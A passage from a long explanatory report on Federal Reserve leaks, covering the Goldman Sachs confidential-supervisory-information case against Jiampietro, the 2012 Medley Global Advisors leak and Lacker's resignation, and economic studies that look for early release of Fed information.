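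Three weeks later the Supreme Court decided *Lucia v. SEC*. It held that the SEC's administrative law judges were officers, whom only the president, a court or the head of a department can appoint under the Constitution, and that SEC staff had therefore appointed them improperly. The ruling also cast doubt on the appointments of judges at other agencies. On 11 September the Board threw out McNeil's recommendation because of *Lucia* and sent the case to a different judge, without finding that McNeil had treated Jiampietro unfairly. Whang took over the case in early 2020 and also treated the June 2017 ruling as void.

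### What Whang found about knowledge

Jiampietro argued that the Board's rule covered only CSI that the Board had itself "made available", not stolen papers. On that reading, someone who found an examination report in a Starbucks could use it freely. Whang rejected this argument in the Federal Reserve Board's December 2021 order, reasoning that the rule applied to "any person in possession" of the information and that it would make little sense to restrict people who received CSI lawfully but not anyone else.

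She also held that a person can break the rule without knowing that the information is protected, although merely receiving it is not enough. Someone who uses or discloses it cannot plead ignorance if they had reason to notice objective signs that it was sensitive, nonpublic and a regulator's property. She allowed that a person might escape liability for using material in good faith after it had passed through several hands and become unrecognisable.

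She reached a split decision by applying this test. Bansal's email contained a clear warning about the draft framework, so at best Jiampietro "turned a blind eye", and he knew from his time at the FDIC that bank ratings were secret. The reworked text in the Bank B slides had no such warning, so she left that part of the case for a hearing.

On the effect, Whang counted the $50 million that Goldman paid NYDFS as a loss Jiampietro had helped to cause. He objected that he had no part in the settlement and that it punished failings across the firm. She answered that several people can cause the same loss, and that otherwise a bank's decision to settle would protect the individuals whose conduct had exposed it to liability. Her answer seems reasonable on causation, and she was careful not to treat Goldman's admissions as proof of what Jiampietro had done.

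The Board had not yet proved culpability. Whang said the two established incidents might reflect poor judgement or negligence, and that neither amounted to continuing disregard. At the end of 2021, the Board had established the elements needed for a fine, with the amount still to be decided, but not those needed for a ban.

### Jiampietro's defence

Jiampietro's strongest argument was about the theft itself. According to his lawsuit, Bansal told Romanoff when the leak came out, and later told the sentencing judge, that nobody at Goldman had asked him to steal documents or knew that he had. Bansal said he wanted to impress his new employer and finish his assignments. The lawsuit also says that federal prosecutors, the SEC, NYDFS and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, all investigated Jiampietro and took no action against him. None of this proves his innocence, and Bansal's record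 of dishonesty makes him an unreliable witness whether he is clearing his boss or accusing him. But it leaves the Board's most serious allegation with little support.

Jiampietro also said he did not know that the papers he handled were restricted. He cited the lack of training and pointed out that Goldman had no policy specifically on CSI. He said its lawyers had advised that client banks were responsible for getting permission before sharing anything. He named close to a hundred people at Goldman and its clients who, he said, had understood the rules as he did. Goldman's own lawyers partly supported him, telling the Board that many employees were "insufficiently familiar" with how the law protected CSI.

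In March 2022 Whang refused to admit the lawyers' letters, because other people's confusion did not show what Jiampietro himself believed. She did let him argue that Goldman had never trained him, since this was relevant to his good faith. That concession was important because the coming hearing was to cover his use of client banks' CSI since 2012, and the lack of training was a much better excuse for that than for papers brought over from the Fed.

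Jiampietro also argued that the material was not clearly marked. He said that the stolen text filled three pages of a 150-page presentation and cited public sources, so a reader would assume it was public. The subject line of the email containing the model-risk survey named the Fed but did not say the survey was confidential. If he read no further, as he claimed, little would have warned him. His argument is persuasive for the slides and plausible for the survey. It fails for the draft framework, because Bansal warned him in the covering email, as a label would have, and he replied to that email.

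Jiampietro said that he had only reported the information about Bank A's rating to his superiors, as his job required. According to the lawsuit, Romanoff had testified that this was consistent with Goldman's policies. Whang replied that the rule has no exception for co-workers. The facts also do not fit well with a report of wrongdoing, because the call was about how to advise Bank A that day, and no one alerted the compliance department for two more days.

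His complaints about procedure have mixed merit. He said McNeil had let him question only Bansal under oath. If so, this was a serious handicap, because the case was built partly on interviews with others. He also said the Board's lawyers had switched to a new theory, that he should have noticed what Bansal was doing. When they asked for a ruling without a hearing, they did leave out the claim that he had ordered the theft. But the Board had already accused him, in its original notice, of failing to supervise Bansal and of using CSI without permission since 2012.

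He also damaged his credibility by giving conflicting accounts of his position at Goldman. He told Whang that he had been an ordinary employee, to avoid the stricter duties of an officer. But in a Delaware lawsuit over his legal fees, he had sworn that he was an officer, which would have entitled him to have Goldman pay them. Whang called this "naked gamesmanship".

Jiampietro argued that the Board had no power over him because he worked for a Goldman subsidiary that was neither a bank nor a bank holding company. McNeil rejected this argument and Whang adopted his conclusion, but the case settled before an appeal court could review it.

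### The settlement and the missing fine

Whang had scheduled the hearing for 21 March to 1 April 2022. According to JD Supra, the prohibition order is dated 1 April, and the Federal Reserve Board (2022) announced it six days later. Jiampietro neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Ford said that his client had left the industry seven years earlier and that "the endless litigation no longer made sense", Banking Dive (2022) reported.

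The order's wording is milder than the original charges. In the passage that RegReport quoted, the Board said Jiampietro had used and disclosed CSI without authorisation and had failed to deal with a subordinate who did the same. The Board did not claim in that passage that he had asked for stolen documents.

The Board appears to have dropped the $337,500 fine, although Whang had found the legal elements for it in place. Its announcement mentioned only the ban, and said that this would end the proceedings. The Board had not yet proved that it was entitled to a ban, but got one by agreement. The agreement made sense for both sides, because a ban had little effect on a man who had already left banking, and the Board avoided a hearing on his state of mind at which its main witness would have been Bansal.

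### Were the punishments too light, or aimed at the wrong people?

Pedrogrima called Gross's fine "measly" and saw it as evidence of the revolving door between government and big banks. Prosecutors also thought his conduct justified prison. It was more than a mistake, because Gross repeatedly emailed out papers he had promised to protect, and he was the one person who could have stopped the leak by saying no. In favor of leniency, both men lost their careers, and Gorenstein found that the leak had done "no harm" to any institution, as quoted in Jiampietro's lawsuit.

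Probation seems defensible for this amount of harm. The judge's point about deterrence is weaker. Public shame deters only people who expect to be caught, and this leak was discovered because Bansal sent an attachment to the wrong person.

The sanctions did not closely match each man's blame. The Board sought a fine from Jiampietro 67 times as large as the one Bansal paid, although Bansal had admitted a crime. Bansal's fine was criminal and the one sought from Jiampietro was civil, and Jiampietro seems to have paid nothing. All three men received the same permanent ban, even though two had admitted theft and the Board never proved that Jiampietro was dishonest. Jiampietro waited more than seven years after his dismissal for an outcome, while Bansal's case took about a year to reach a plea.

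Goldman's penalties totaled $86.3 million, by far the largest sum, and the firm had spent another $7 million or more on legal fees and other costs by late 2021. That is a lot for a leak that lasted about ten weeks, but the penalties also covered weak controls going back to at least 2012 and Goldman's use of Fed material to seek business. Goldman reported the leak the day it found it, and too harsh a punishment would give the next firm a reason to keep quiet. The clearest gap in the punishments is that neither settlement sanctioned an executive senior to Jiampietro, although Goldman had admitted a failure of management.

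Jiampietro also argued that the Fed's own "gross negligence" and "supervisory failures" should stop it from punishing him. Whang barred the defence as a matter of law, because a person cannot use it against an agency enforcing a statute in the public interest. She did not examine whether the Fed had been negligent, and her ruling kept that question out of the hearing.

The accusation is unfair to the extent that it treats the others as scapegoats. Bansal and Gross admitted their crimes, NYDFS reached its own conclusions about Goldman, and Jiampietro admitted passing on the rating. But the Board owned the stolen information, prosecuted Jiampietro and would have made the final decision on his ban. Its orders against Goldman and Jiampietro did not address how Gross's managers had supervised him, or why about 20 emails to a private address had not led anyone to stop him sooner.

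## How did the rate-setting committee's deliberations reach Medley Global Advisors in 2012?

The person who first gave Medley Global Advisors the committee's confidential information remains unidentified in 2026. Emails let investigators trace the Goldman documents from sender to recipient, but no similar trail has become public for the Medley leak. Jeffrey Lacker, then president of the Richmond Fed, is the only insider who has admitted to taking part. He said he had confirmed, by not objecting, something that the Medley analyst Regina Schleiger already knew.

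The leak played out over three weeks, which Burns set out in a Reuters timeline:

- 12–13 September 2012: The FOMC met and agreed to buy $40 billion of mortgage-backed securities a month. This was its third round of large-scale bond purchases, known as QE3. Lacker cast the only vote against.
- 28 September: The Wall Street Journal published an article on how Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, had won colleagues over to the purchases.
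- 2 October: Lacker and Schleiger spoke by phone.
- 3 October: Medley sent its clients a special report by Schleiger, "Fed: December Bound".
- 4 October: The Fed published the minutes of the September meeting.

The phone call fell between the end of the blackout and the release of the minutes.

### What Medley told its clients

In the autumn of 2012 the Fed was adding about $85 billion a month to its long-term bond holdings through two programmes. Under the first, which was new, it bought mortgage bonds. Under the second, nicknamed Operation Twist, which had been running for some time, it sold Treasury bonds that were close to maturity and used the money to buy $45 billion a month of longer-term ones.

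Operation Twist was due to end in December, and the Fed was running out of short-term bonds to sell. Bond investors wanted to know what would happen in January. In its September statement the committee had promised more purchases if the job market did not improve substantially, but it had not said what it would buy or how much.

Schleiger wrote in her report that the job market was "unlikely to be substantial enough to stave off new Treasury purchases into 2013", as quoted in investingLive's *Fed launched secret inquiry after Medley report predicting FOMC action* (2014). ProPublica's *Leak at Federal Reserve Revealed Confidential Bond-Buying Details* recounted that she also described the thinking of Bernanke and the vice chairs, Janet Yellen and Bill Dudley, and explained how staff had drafted the policy options. Staff had worked past midnight on one draft.

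Some of this became public the next day, but the most useful parts did not. The comparison below uses the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2012) and the description of Medley's report in ProPublica's *What We Still Don't Know About the Fed's Leak Investigation*.

| Subject | Medley, 3 October | Minutes, 4 October | Decision, 12 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
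| Disagreement over QE3 | "Intense debate" | A long account of the arguments, without names | Not applicable |
| Treasury purchases after December | Likely to continue | "Additional asset purchases" if the job market stayed weak | Continued |
| Monthly amount | About $45 billion | No figure for 2013 | $45 billion |
| Unemployment rate at which the Fed would consider raising interest rates | 6.5%, favoured by the leadership | Policymakers discussed thresholds, but the minutes give no figure | 6.5% |

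Medley's clients learned about the new purchases and the threshold ten weeks before the public did, though many accounts describe the leak as a one-day head start on the minutes. The Intercept's *A Federal Reserve Bank Ignored Insider Trading Investigation When Re-Appointing Its President*, for instance, lists the $45 billion plan among the things the minutes would disclose on 4 October. The only $45 billion figure in the minutes is the existing pace of Operation Twist.

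### What the information was worth

When the Fed buys long-term bonds, it tends to raise their prices and lower their yields. The new programme would buy $45 billion of them a month, or $540 billion a year. From January, the Fed would pay for them with newly created money instead of selling other bonds, which made the programme a larger stimulus than the one it replaced. An investor who was sure in early October that the programme was coming could buy long-term bonds before other investors had factored it in.

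The size of the advantage this gave Medley's clients is less certain. A good analyst could have guessed the $45 billion figure, since the Fed was already buying that much. When the New York Fed surveyed bond dealers before the committee's October meeting, they overwhelmingly expected monthly Treasury purchases of $45 billion after the December meeting. But the dealers probably answered after Medley's report and the minutes had come out, so the survey can't show what they would have expected without them. The 6.5% threshold was harder to guess. Even for the $45 billion, an investor who knows what the committee's leaders want can bet more heavily than one who is guessing.

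ProPublica noted that the yield on ten-year Treasuries rose from 1.62% the day before the meeting to 1.72% on 5 October, the day after the minutes came out. That is poor evidence that Medley's clients made money, because news of extra buying should have pushed yields down, and the government also published its monthly jobs figures on 5 October. None of the published accounts names a client who traded on the report.

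### How silence can confirm a secret

In a statement on 4 April 2017, Lacker said that Schleiger had brought up "an important non-public detail about one of the policy options", as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Lacker's resignation raises big question about the real Fed leaker*. The published extracts do not specify the detail, but The Intercept identified it as the $45 billion of Treasury purchases. Such policy options belong to the committee's most restricted class of information.

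Lacker said he should have declined to comment and perhaps ended the call, but he did neither. When he saw the detail in print the next day, he realised that Schleiger could have taken his silence as confirmation.

An analyst can learn something from silence if the official would have reacted differently to a mistake. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an analyst is 60% sure of a detail and mentions it to an official as if it were common knowledge. The official lets a true detail pass three times out of four. If it is false, the official is tempted to correct it or sounds puzzled, and lets it pass only one time in four. After hearing no objection, the analyst should be about 82% sure:

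0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25) ≈ 0.82

The official has revealed something without commenting on it. If the official declined to comment on every detail, true or false, the analyst's estimate would stay at 60%.

An official has to refuse consistently, because saying "no comment" or hanging up only when the analyst is right gives the secret away. Lacker's second suggestion, ending the call, would therefore have been risky unless he hung up whenever anyone raised the committee's confidential business.

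According to ThinkAdvisor, he admitted that he had not told the committee that Schleiger had confidential information. A warning on 2 October would have reached the Fed a day before the report went out and given investigators a specific detail to trace.

### Is Lacker's account believable?

Only Lacker's side of the conversation is public. His lawyers released the statement after he had spoken to the FBI, so he had reason to keep it consistent with what he had told the agents, but also to admit as little as possible. Naked Capitalism (2017), a financial blog hostile to the Fed's leadership, compared the statement to a plea bargain in which Lacker admitted the smallest breach that would suffice. It also pointed out that if he was telling the truth, at least one other person had given Schleiger the information.

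Medley's report fits the second possibility better. Schleiger knew which threshold the leadership favoured and how late the Board's staff had worked, and a president in Richmond who opposed the whole programme was not the obvious source for either. According to ProPublica, about five dozen people had access to the committee's deliberations, and Schleiger may have put her report together from what several of them told her.

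The economist Annette Vissing-Jorgensen argued in *Central Banking with Many Voices* (2020) that policymakers who disagree leak selectively to move market expectations towards the policy they want, because the committee dislikes surprising investors. She thought the Medley case fitted this pattern, since Lacker was a "hawk", someone who favours tighter policy, and the report emphasised the conditions attached to the Fed's plans. But the report's main message was that more purchases were coming. If it moved expectations at all, it made the policy Lacker had voted against harder to abandon, so the pattern fits a supporter of the purchases better than it fits him.

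### The internal review

Bernanke ordered an inquiry on 4 October, the day the minutes came out, according to Talking Biz News. He gave the job to Scott Alvarez, the general counsel, and William English, the committee's secretary. This followed a procedure that the committee had adopted in January 2011, after critics complained that former Fed officials were selling their access to it. The secretary and the general counsel would carry out a first review of any suspected leak and report to the chair, and the general counsel would decide whether to involve the inspector general. (The rules now require a referral.)

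Both men had attended the September meeting, so they knew exactly what was secret, but they were also investigating their own colleagues and the policymakers they advised.

At the next meeting, on 23–24 October, Bernanke told the committee, "My own sense is that the leaks were probably unintentional." He blamed good reporters who talked to a lot of people, asked everyone to be more careful and promised further steps if the findings warranted them. The Fed released the remarks in January 2018 with its 2012 transcripts, and they appear in Fox Business' *Possible Fed Leaks Prompted Warning From Bernanke in 2012*. His explanation was a reasonable first guess about the Journal article, but in offering it before any interviews had produced results, he also signaled that he did not expect to find a culprit.

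By November, Alvarez and English had sent out a questionnaire asking people whether they had been in touch with Schleiger or the Journal. According to the Fed's later summary, the reviewers contacted 300 people, interviewed about 60 and examined emails and other records covering 1 June to 3 October. "Only a few" people reported any contact with Schleiger.

Lacker was one of the people they questioned. In December 2012 he filled in the questionnaire and was interviewed by Alvarez, and he later admitted that he did not give a full account of the call either time. He left out that Schleiger had the confidential detail before she published it. This was probably the review's most damaging setback. If Lacker had answered truthfully, Alvarez would have learned that the original leak had happened by 2 October and included a particular policy option. He could then have asked who had known about that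 option and spoken to Medley in the 19 days between the meeting and that date.

The review ended in mid-March 2013 without identifying a source. According to Vissing-Jorgensen's survey of the transcripts, the committee discussed the leaks at four meetings from October 2012 to March 2013, and at the last one it discussed the lack of results. Neither her survey nor the Dow Jones report carried by Fox Business names the person who informed Medley.

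### The inspector general's first attempt

The inspector general's office learned of the leak from an anonymous tip rather than from Alvarez. The best evidence of what happened next is more than 400 pages of the office's files, which the Fed released in 2020 with heavy redactions. Bloomberg's *New Fed Documents Raise Questions Over How 2012 Leak Was Handled* dates the tip to February 2013. The office opened its own investigation in March, shortly before Alvarez finished his. HuffPost (2015) reported that the Fed had not asked for the office's investigation.

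Investigators received the names of the 60 people Alvarez's team had interviewed. In an August 2014 memo recommending that the office close the case, they complained that Fed officials had not cooperated with requests for interview notes and access to staff. The Fed had also refused their request for Alvarez's final report "because it contained FOMC information the OIG was not entitled to receive."

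The refusal complied with the rules, but it meant that the Fed's independent watchdog, which was investigating a leak of FOMC information, could not read the main report on that leak because the report contained FOMC information. The chair or the committee could have made an exception, but the files do not show whether anyone asked for one.

Alvarez and English rejected the criticism. They told Bloomberg that they had cooperated fully, that the inspector general had broader powers than they did and that the redactions hid how much they had helped. Bloomberg also found contradictions in the investigators' complaints. In one memo, for example, investigators blamed a decision not to report the leaks to the inspector general's office, although the office had heard of them before Alvarez's review ended.

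Alvarez added that the inspector general had access to all Board employees in Washington and that nobody had blocked an interview. His assurance answered only part of the complaint, because it did not cover Lacker, who worked for the Richmond Fed.

The investigators found that Schleiger and the Journal's reporter had both been in contact with committee members and senior staff many times, but could not establish who had leaked. The office closed the case on 1 December 2014.

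### Reporters and Congress reopen the case

The leak became public by the end of that same day, more than two years after it happened, when ProPublica and Bloomberg reported on Medley's newsletter and the secret inquiry. ProPublica then asked for every mention of the leak in the committee's transcripts. It reported that the Fed found about nine pages and declined to release them before 2018, under its usual five-year rule.

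Members of Congress from both parties took up the case in early 2015. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Elijah Cummings, both Democrats, wrote to Alvarez in February, citing ProPublica's findings (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren). Senator Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, demanded the results of the internal review and accused the Fed of using monetary policy as a cloak, according to UPI (2015).

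An anonymous letter may have mattered more. Its author claimed that someone at the Fed had leaked confidential information to Medley "and other firms" before the September decision. The released version redacts that person's name or title. Bloomberg found that the inspector general reopened the case after the Fed received this letter. Reuters' *Congressman says criminal probe opened into 2012 Fed leak* (2015) reported that the case was reopened on 4 March 2015 and that a criminal investigation was under way, citing a letter by Jeb Hensarling, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee.

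On 23 March the Fed gave Congress a short summary of the 2012–13 review. Hensarling wanted more and asked on 15 April for the names of the people involved, but the Fed did not answer by the 22 April deadline, according to Today's General Counsel's *Fed Dodges Lawmaker's Order To Reveal Internal Leakers* (2015).

Janet Yellen, who had succeeded Bernanke as chair, replied on 4 May. Yellen (2015) agreed to give Congress the names of everyone who had reported contact with Medley if it kept them confidential. She made only her own name public. As vice chair, she had met Schleiger on 11 June 2012 to hear Schleiger's views on international developments. She said she had disclosed nothing confidential, and that in any case nobody could have described the September meeting in June.

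Her point about timing is sound for what was said in September. It does not by itself answer the anonymous letter, which alleged leaks before the September decision, but nothing public connects that allegation to her. The meeting was already public, in a calendar the Fed released in 2013. Still, it showed how ordinary such contacts were. As the Fed's second most senior official, she had met privately with an analyst whose firm sold clients its insight into the Fed. Three years later, she was in charge of the Fed's response to a leak to that same analyst.

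Hensarling issued a subpoena for documents that month. Yellen called it "extremely broad" and said the Fed would provide access once doing so would no longer interfere with the criminal investigation. National Mortgage Professional's *Yellen Again Rebuffs GOP on Leak Subpoena* (2015) reported that on 17 June Hensarling and his colleague Sean Duffy accused her of "willful obstruction".

Her reason for waiting had some support. By her account, the inspector general had asked the House committee not to interview Fed staff until his office had finished. Still, the delay lasted almost two more years.

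### The criminal inquiry and Lacker's resignation

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan, the FBI and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, joined the inspector general's investigation. They had powers that Alvarez lacked, including the power to treat a false answer as a possible crime. They interviewed Lacker in 2015, and this time he said that his conversation with Schleiger had included confidential information.

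The investigation then seems to have slowed. Medley considered itself a news organisation, which, according to The Intercept, raised questions under the First Amendment's protection for the press and hampered the inquiry. Medley's claim had some basis, because it published reports and belonged to the group that owns the Financial Times. But it sold those reports to investors who might trade on them, while anyone could buy the Journal.

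None of this explains why Lacker kept his job for so long. The Richmond Fed's directors voted unanimously on 16 December 2015 to reappoint him and praised his performance. On 7 January 2016 their chairman sent the Board a second letter with "a fuller description" of their evaluation, but the Fed blacked out the rest before releasing the letter. The Board approved the reappointment by February. The campaign group Fed Up obtained the letters and noted that none of the other ten Reserve Banks reappointing their presidents had sent anything similar.

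Fed Up suspected that the second letter dealt with the investigation, which is plausible given the timing, but the visible text does not prove it. If the directors or the Board knew, they kept in office a policymaker who had admitted discussing confidential information with an analyst. If they did not, neither Lacker nor the investigators had told the people responsible for supervising him.

Lacker announced in January 2017 that he would retire in October. He instead left on 4 April, the day he published his statement. He said he might have broken the rule against giving a firm a prestige advantage over its competitors, but had never intended to reveal confidential information, according to Fortune's *Richmond Fed's Jeffrey Lacker Is Resigning Over Leaks With Medley Analyst* (2017). He did not explain the gap between his FBI interview and the announcement. The Richmond Fed said only that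 its directors had taken "appropriate actions" after learning the outcome of the investigations.

The inspector general, Mark Bialek, announced on the same day that his office would close its investigation. *Statement From Mark Bialek, Inspector General* (Bialek, 2017) announced the closure in two sentences, neither of which contained a finding.

Lacker's lawyer said in April 2017 that his client would not face charges over the leak, and Dow Jones confirmed in January 2018 that no one else had been charged. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that nobody had accused Medley, the Journal or their employees of wrongdoing. Lacker left his job seven months earlier than planned and lost much of his reputation. As of 2020, he was the only Fed policymaker Vissing-Jorgensen knew to have resigned over a leak.

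### Was it a cover-up?

Critics on the left and the right questioned how the Fed had handled its inquiry into the leak. Business Insider's *The Fed's leak is giving ammunition to its harshest critics* called the affair proof of a central bank cover-up. Hensarling claimed that the Fed had dropped its inquiry at the request of several committee members, according to a CNN report quoted by Campaign for Liberty, a group that wants Congress to audit the Fed. Warren and Cummings (2017) were more cautious, saying in *Statement from Senator Warren and Ranking Member Cummings* that the internal investigation had appeared to stall until they raised it.

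In its March 2015 summary, the Fed said that it had followed its own procedure and that "nearly everything" in Medley's report had already appeared in the Journal. According to Fox Business' *Fed review finds no evidence of deliberate leaks from interest-rate policy meeting*, the Fed found no sign of a deliberate leak and said that any disclosures seemed "unintentional or careless" and did not include details of policy proposals.

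Parts of this defence are weak. ProPublica compared the two publications and found that the Journal had mostly described how Bernanke built his majority, while Medley looked ahead. Only Medley's report included the $45 billion, the 6.5% threshold and the late nights. ProPublica read the words "unintentional or careless" as describing disclosures to the Journal, whose story, according to the summary, drew on numerous Board members, Reserve Bank presidents and staff. The words could hardly apply to Medley's source, because Alvarez did not know who that was and so could not know whether the person had been careless.

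The Fed also treated this leak differently from others. In 1996, when Reuters reported how many Reserve Bank presidents wanted a rate rise, Alan Greenspan asked the FBI for help. In April 2013, only weeks after the Medley review ended, a Fed employee accidentally emailed the minutes to 154 people a day early, and the Fed contacted two market regulators to check for suspicious trading. There is no evidence that Alvarez considered contacting regulators about the Medley leak, even though Medley's readers were professional investors. Checking trading records early could have shown whether anyone had profited, though it might not have identified the source.

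Other accusations go further than the evidence. If the Fed abandoned the review at the committee's request, it did so only after the review was written up, because the inspector general later asked for the final report and could not get it. Nobody has shown that Alvarez, Bernanke or Yellen knew who the source was. The only documented concealment was by Lacker, who hid the call from Alvarez too. The inspector general and the FBI had much stronger powers and no obvious reason to protect the committee, but they did not publicly identify the source either.

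The Fed's conduct looks more like institutional self-protection than a plot to shield a known leaker. It had insiders investigate their colleagues, kept their report from the watchdog, and disclosed nothing to the public until reporters did. The effect was much the same for the person who first talked to Medley, because the phone calls that investigators needed to reconstruct were two and a half years old by the time those with real powers reopened the case.

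## How often does interest-rate information get out early?

The Medley leak came to light because the firm put what it knew in writing. A policymaker's hint over lunch leaves no such record, so any count of known leaks is probably too low. Economists have therefore looked for indirect signs of leaks in share prices, officials' calendars, taxi records and futures trading. They found several odd patterns, each with at least one innocent explanation.

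### A two-week rhythm in share prices

In *Stock Returns over the FOMC Cycle*, Cieslak, Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen (2014) grouped trading days into weeks counted from the last scheduled FOMC meeting. Week 0 starts the day before the committee announces its decision. For each week, they measured how much more US shares earned than Treasury bills. Their 2018 draft covers 184 meetings from 1994 to 2016.

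| Week relative to the meeting | Average return above Treasury bills |
| --- | --- |
| −1 | About zero |
| 0 | 0.57% |
| 1 | −0.18% |
| 2 | 0.33% |
| 3 | −0.18% |
| 4 | 0.46% |
| 5 | −0.09% |
| 6 | 0.60% (few observations) |

Over those 23 years, all of the extra return from holding shares instead of Treasury bills came in the even weeks. A dollar invested in shares only in even weeks would have grown to $15.22, compared with $7.68 for a dollar kept in shares throughout.

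Cieslak and her colleagues linked this pattern to a little-known series of Fed meetings. Each Reserve Bank has to propose a discount rate, the rate at which the Fed lends to banks, at least every two weeks. The Board meets to consider the proposals, and its members also discuss the economy and monetary policy. Even-week returns were unusually high only in the five days after a Board meeting. Six of the Fed's seven rate changes between scheduled FOMC meetings also fell in even weeks.

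When shares had fallen, they also tended to recover in even weeks but not in odd ones. After the worst fifth of five-day periods, they gained an average of 0.30% the next day if that day was in an even week, and lost about 0.05% if it was in an odd one. Investors seemed to be learning every two weeks that the Fed was ready to help.

Official statements, minutes and other scheduled Fed releases did not explain the even-week gains, and neither did officials' speeches. Cieslak and colleagues therefore concluded that news was probably leaking to investors through private conversations with reporters, analysts and financial firms. They found some support in the work of David Wessel, who covered the Fed for the Wall Street Journal. His articles about the committee also followed a two-week cycle, even when the researchers excluded those published the day after a statement or minutes.

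One motive they suggested was to prepare markets for a change without committing to it. They thought only one motive, learning from the financial sector, was potentially defensible.

The argument by Cieslak and her colleagues has two weak points. First, ruling out other explanations works only if the list of them is complete, and they took the speeches from the Fed's own web pages, which may not list every newspaper or television interview. Second, leaks can contain bad news, so they would push shares up on average for 23 years only if the Fed kept setting looser policy than investors expected. They argue that it did, which is plausible for a period with two deep rounds of rate cuts, but their explanation requires both the leaks and the unexpectedly loose policy.

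"Informal communication" is also a broader category than "leak". A chair who explains the committee's thinking to a reporter may be doing so deliberately and with authority. The price data don't show whether a disclosure was authorized or a breach.

### What governors' calendars add

Two of the same economists, Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen, then looked for the conversations themselves. For *Information Transmission from the Federal Reserve to the Stock Market* (2020), they used freedom-of-information requests and public records to collect 28,771 calendar entries for six Board members between February 2007 and November 2018. They sorted the entries into 47 types of contact and checked which types coincided with the even-week gains.

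The gains were concentrated on days when governors dealt with Fed colleagues. Compared with other even-week days, returns were 0.15 percentage points higher on days when a governor spoke to a Reserve Bank president and 0.22 points higher on days with FOMC business. They were also higher on days with Fed conferences. In the hourly data, gains came after the first contact of the day but not before it, so governors were probably not making contact in response to market moves.

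A competing theory is that investors demand a higher return for holding shares when important Fed news is due. Investors can plan for a scheduled meeting, but they did not know when a governor would call a Reserve Bank president, so the theory does not easily explain gains on the days of those calls.

The calendar evidence still shows only that insiders talked to each other, which is part of their job. Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen found no unusual returns around governors' recorded contacts with the media. They suspected that news got out through staff or Reserve Bank presidents, whose calendars they mostly could not get, or that the Fed had blacked out some media contacts. The Fed also refused to say which president was on each call, and several months of records are missing.

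Some of the results could also be due to chance, because they were significant only at the 10% level. At that level, testing 47 unrelated types of contact would produce four or five significant results by luck. The hourly evidence makes luck a less convincing explanation for the calls with presidents, but does not rule it out.

### Taxi rides between the New York Fed and the banks

New York's taxi regulator has published the times and places of over a billion taxi trips since 2009, without passengers' names. *What Insights Do Taxi Rides Offer into Federal Reserve Leakage?* (Finer, 2018) uses these records to estimate how often people from the New York Fed and large banks met around FOMC meetings from 2009 to 2014.

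Finer counted direct taxi rides between the New York Fed and the banks' main Manhattan offices. He also counted what he called coincidental drop-offs, in which one taxi from the Fed and another from a bank stopped on the same block within ten minutes and about 66 feet of each other. He then compared the counts for the days around each FOMC meeting with those he would expect for that hour, weekday and month, given how busy Manhattan's taxis were.

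The ride data seem to track bankers' movements. When Goldman Sachs moved its headquarters, rides between the new building and other large banks rose sharply, and rides to the old one fell.

Two increases stood out:

- Rides from the banks to the New York Fed roughly doubled between 1 am and 4 am on the night the blackout ended. This amounted to one extra ride at about every other meeting.
- Coincidental drop-offs at lunchtime rose by at least half from around the day before the announcement to a week after it, or slightly more than one extra per meeting. Most of the increase was in dining and shopping areas, away from the financial districts.

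Together, the two increases suggest about 1.6 extra meetings around each announcement, or 13 a year. Finer regards this as a minimum, since people can also walk, take the subway or use a private car. He searched hundreds of combinations of hours and days, which makes a false pattern more likely, but both increases remained significant after he corrected for this.

These meetings could have many innocent explanations. The New York Fed deals with the banks every day as their supervisor and trading partner, and a passenger going from a bank to the Fed late at night may have been a Fed examiner. Staff who had put off meetings during the blackout would also have had more of them afterwards. The post-blackout rides and the lunches closest to the announcement rose mainly in 2012, the year of QE3, so the six-year average is a poor guide to a typical year.

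Finer did not present his results as proof of leaks. He told Marketplace in *What taxi ride data reveals about Fed officials and big banks* (2018) that he was not suggesting intentional leaks or wrongdoing, but that even social contact could accidentally give a banker insight. In an article for ProMarket, he suggested that staff might have become more careful in 2013 because of the leak to Medley.

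In the published version of the research, *When Bankers Go to Hail* (2024), Bradley, Finer and colleagues moved further away from leaks as an explanation. They found that more contact between the Fed and banks tended to precede lower share returns, particularly around the Fed's public announcements. They concluded that the Fed seeks out bankers when it has private reasons to worry about the economy. On this reading, information mostly flows towards the Fed. But a banker who notices the Fed suddenly asking more questions also learns something. Laurence Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, told the Wall Street Journal in 2011 that officials' questions reveal what is on their minds.

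### Trading in the last half hour

The closest thing to a direct sign of leaked decisions comes from trading in the minutes just before an announcement. The Fed used to give accredited reporters its statement early, under embargo, so they could prepare accurate stories. *Can information be locked up?* (Bernile, Hu and Tang, 2016) examined trading during these embargoes from September 1997 to June 2013.

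Researchers used prices of interest-rate futures to identify Federal Reserve announcements that surprised investors. They then compared the volume of trades started by buyers and by sellers in futures on the S&P 500 share index. In the half hour before a surprise, trading tilted in the direction that would prove profitable. This imbalance was 8.4% to 9.4% higher than before announcements that surprised nobody, and was strongest from 20 to 10 minutes before the release.

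Bernile and colleagues found no such pattern in the half hour before the embargo began. They also found none before other agencies released jobs, inflation and growth figures, even though investigators had been looking into leaks from the Labor Department's press room. Traders who were just good at forecasting should have had an edge in these cases too. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a leak during the Fed's embargo, either by someone in the media or by a Fed insider who timed it to look like a media leak.

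Bernile, Hu and Tang could not identify who made the trades or what the traders knew. The pattern appeared mainly before unexpected rate cuts, although a leak should also have helped traders before bad news. The researchers suggested reasons for the difference, including limits on betting against shares.

They estimate that the total profit was between $4.5 million and $210.5 million across all the markets and surprises they studied. The low figure assumes that only the unusual part of the trading was informed, while the high one assumes that informed traders were on the winning side of every trade. Over almost 16 years, that averages about $0.3 million to $13 million a year. Even the high figure is small for markets of this size, though it would be a good income for a few traders.

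### Do the patterns survive later tests?

Other scheduled news is unlikely to cause the two-week cycle. Cieslak and her colleagues checked 20,850 economic data releases, company earnings and the two-week periods over which banks must meet reserve requirements, and none of them explained it. The dates of FOMC meetings also shift from year to year, so the cycle does not line up neatly with other calendars.

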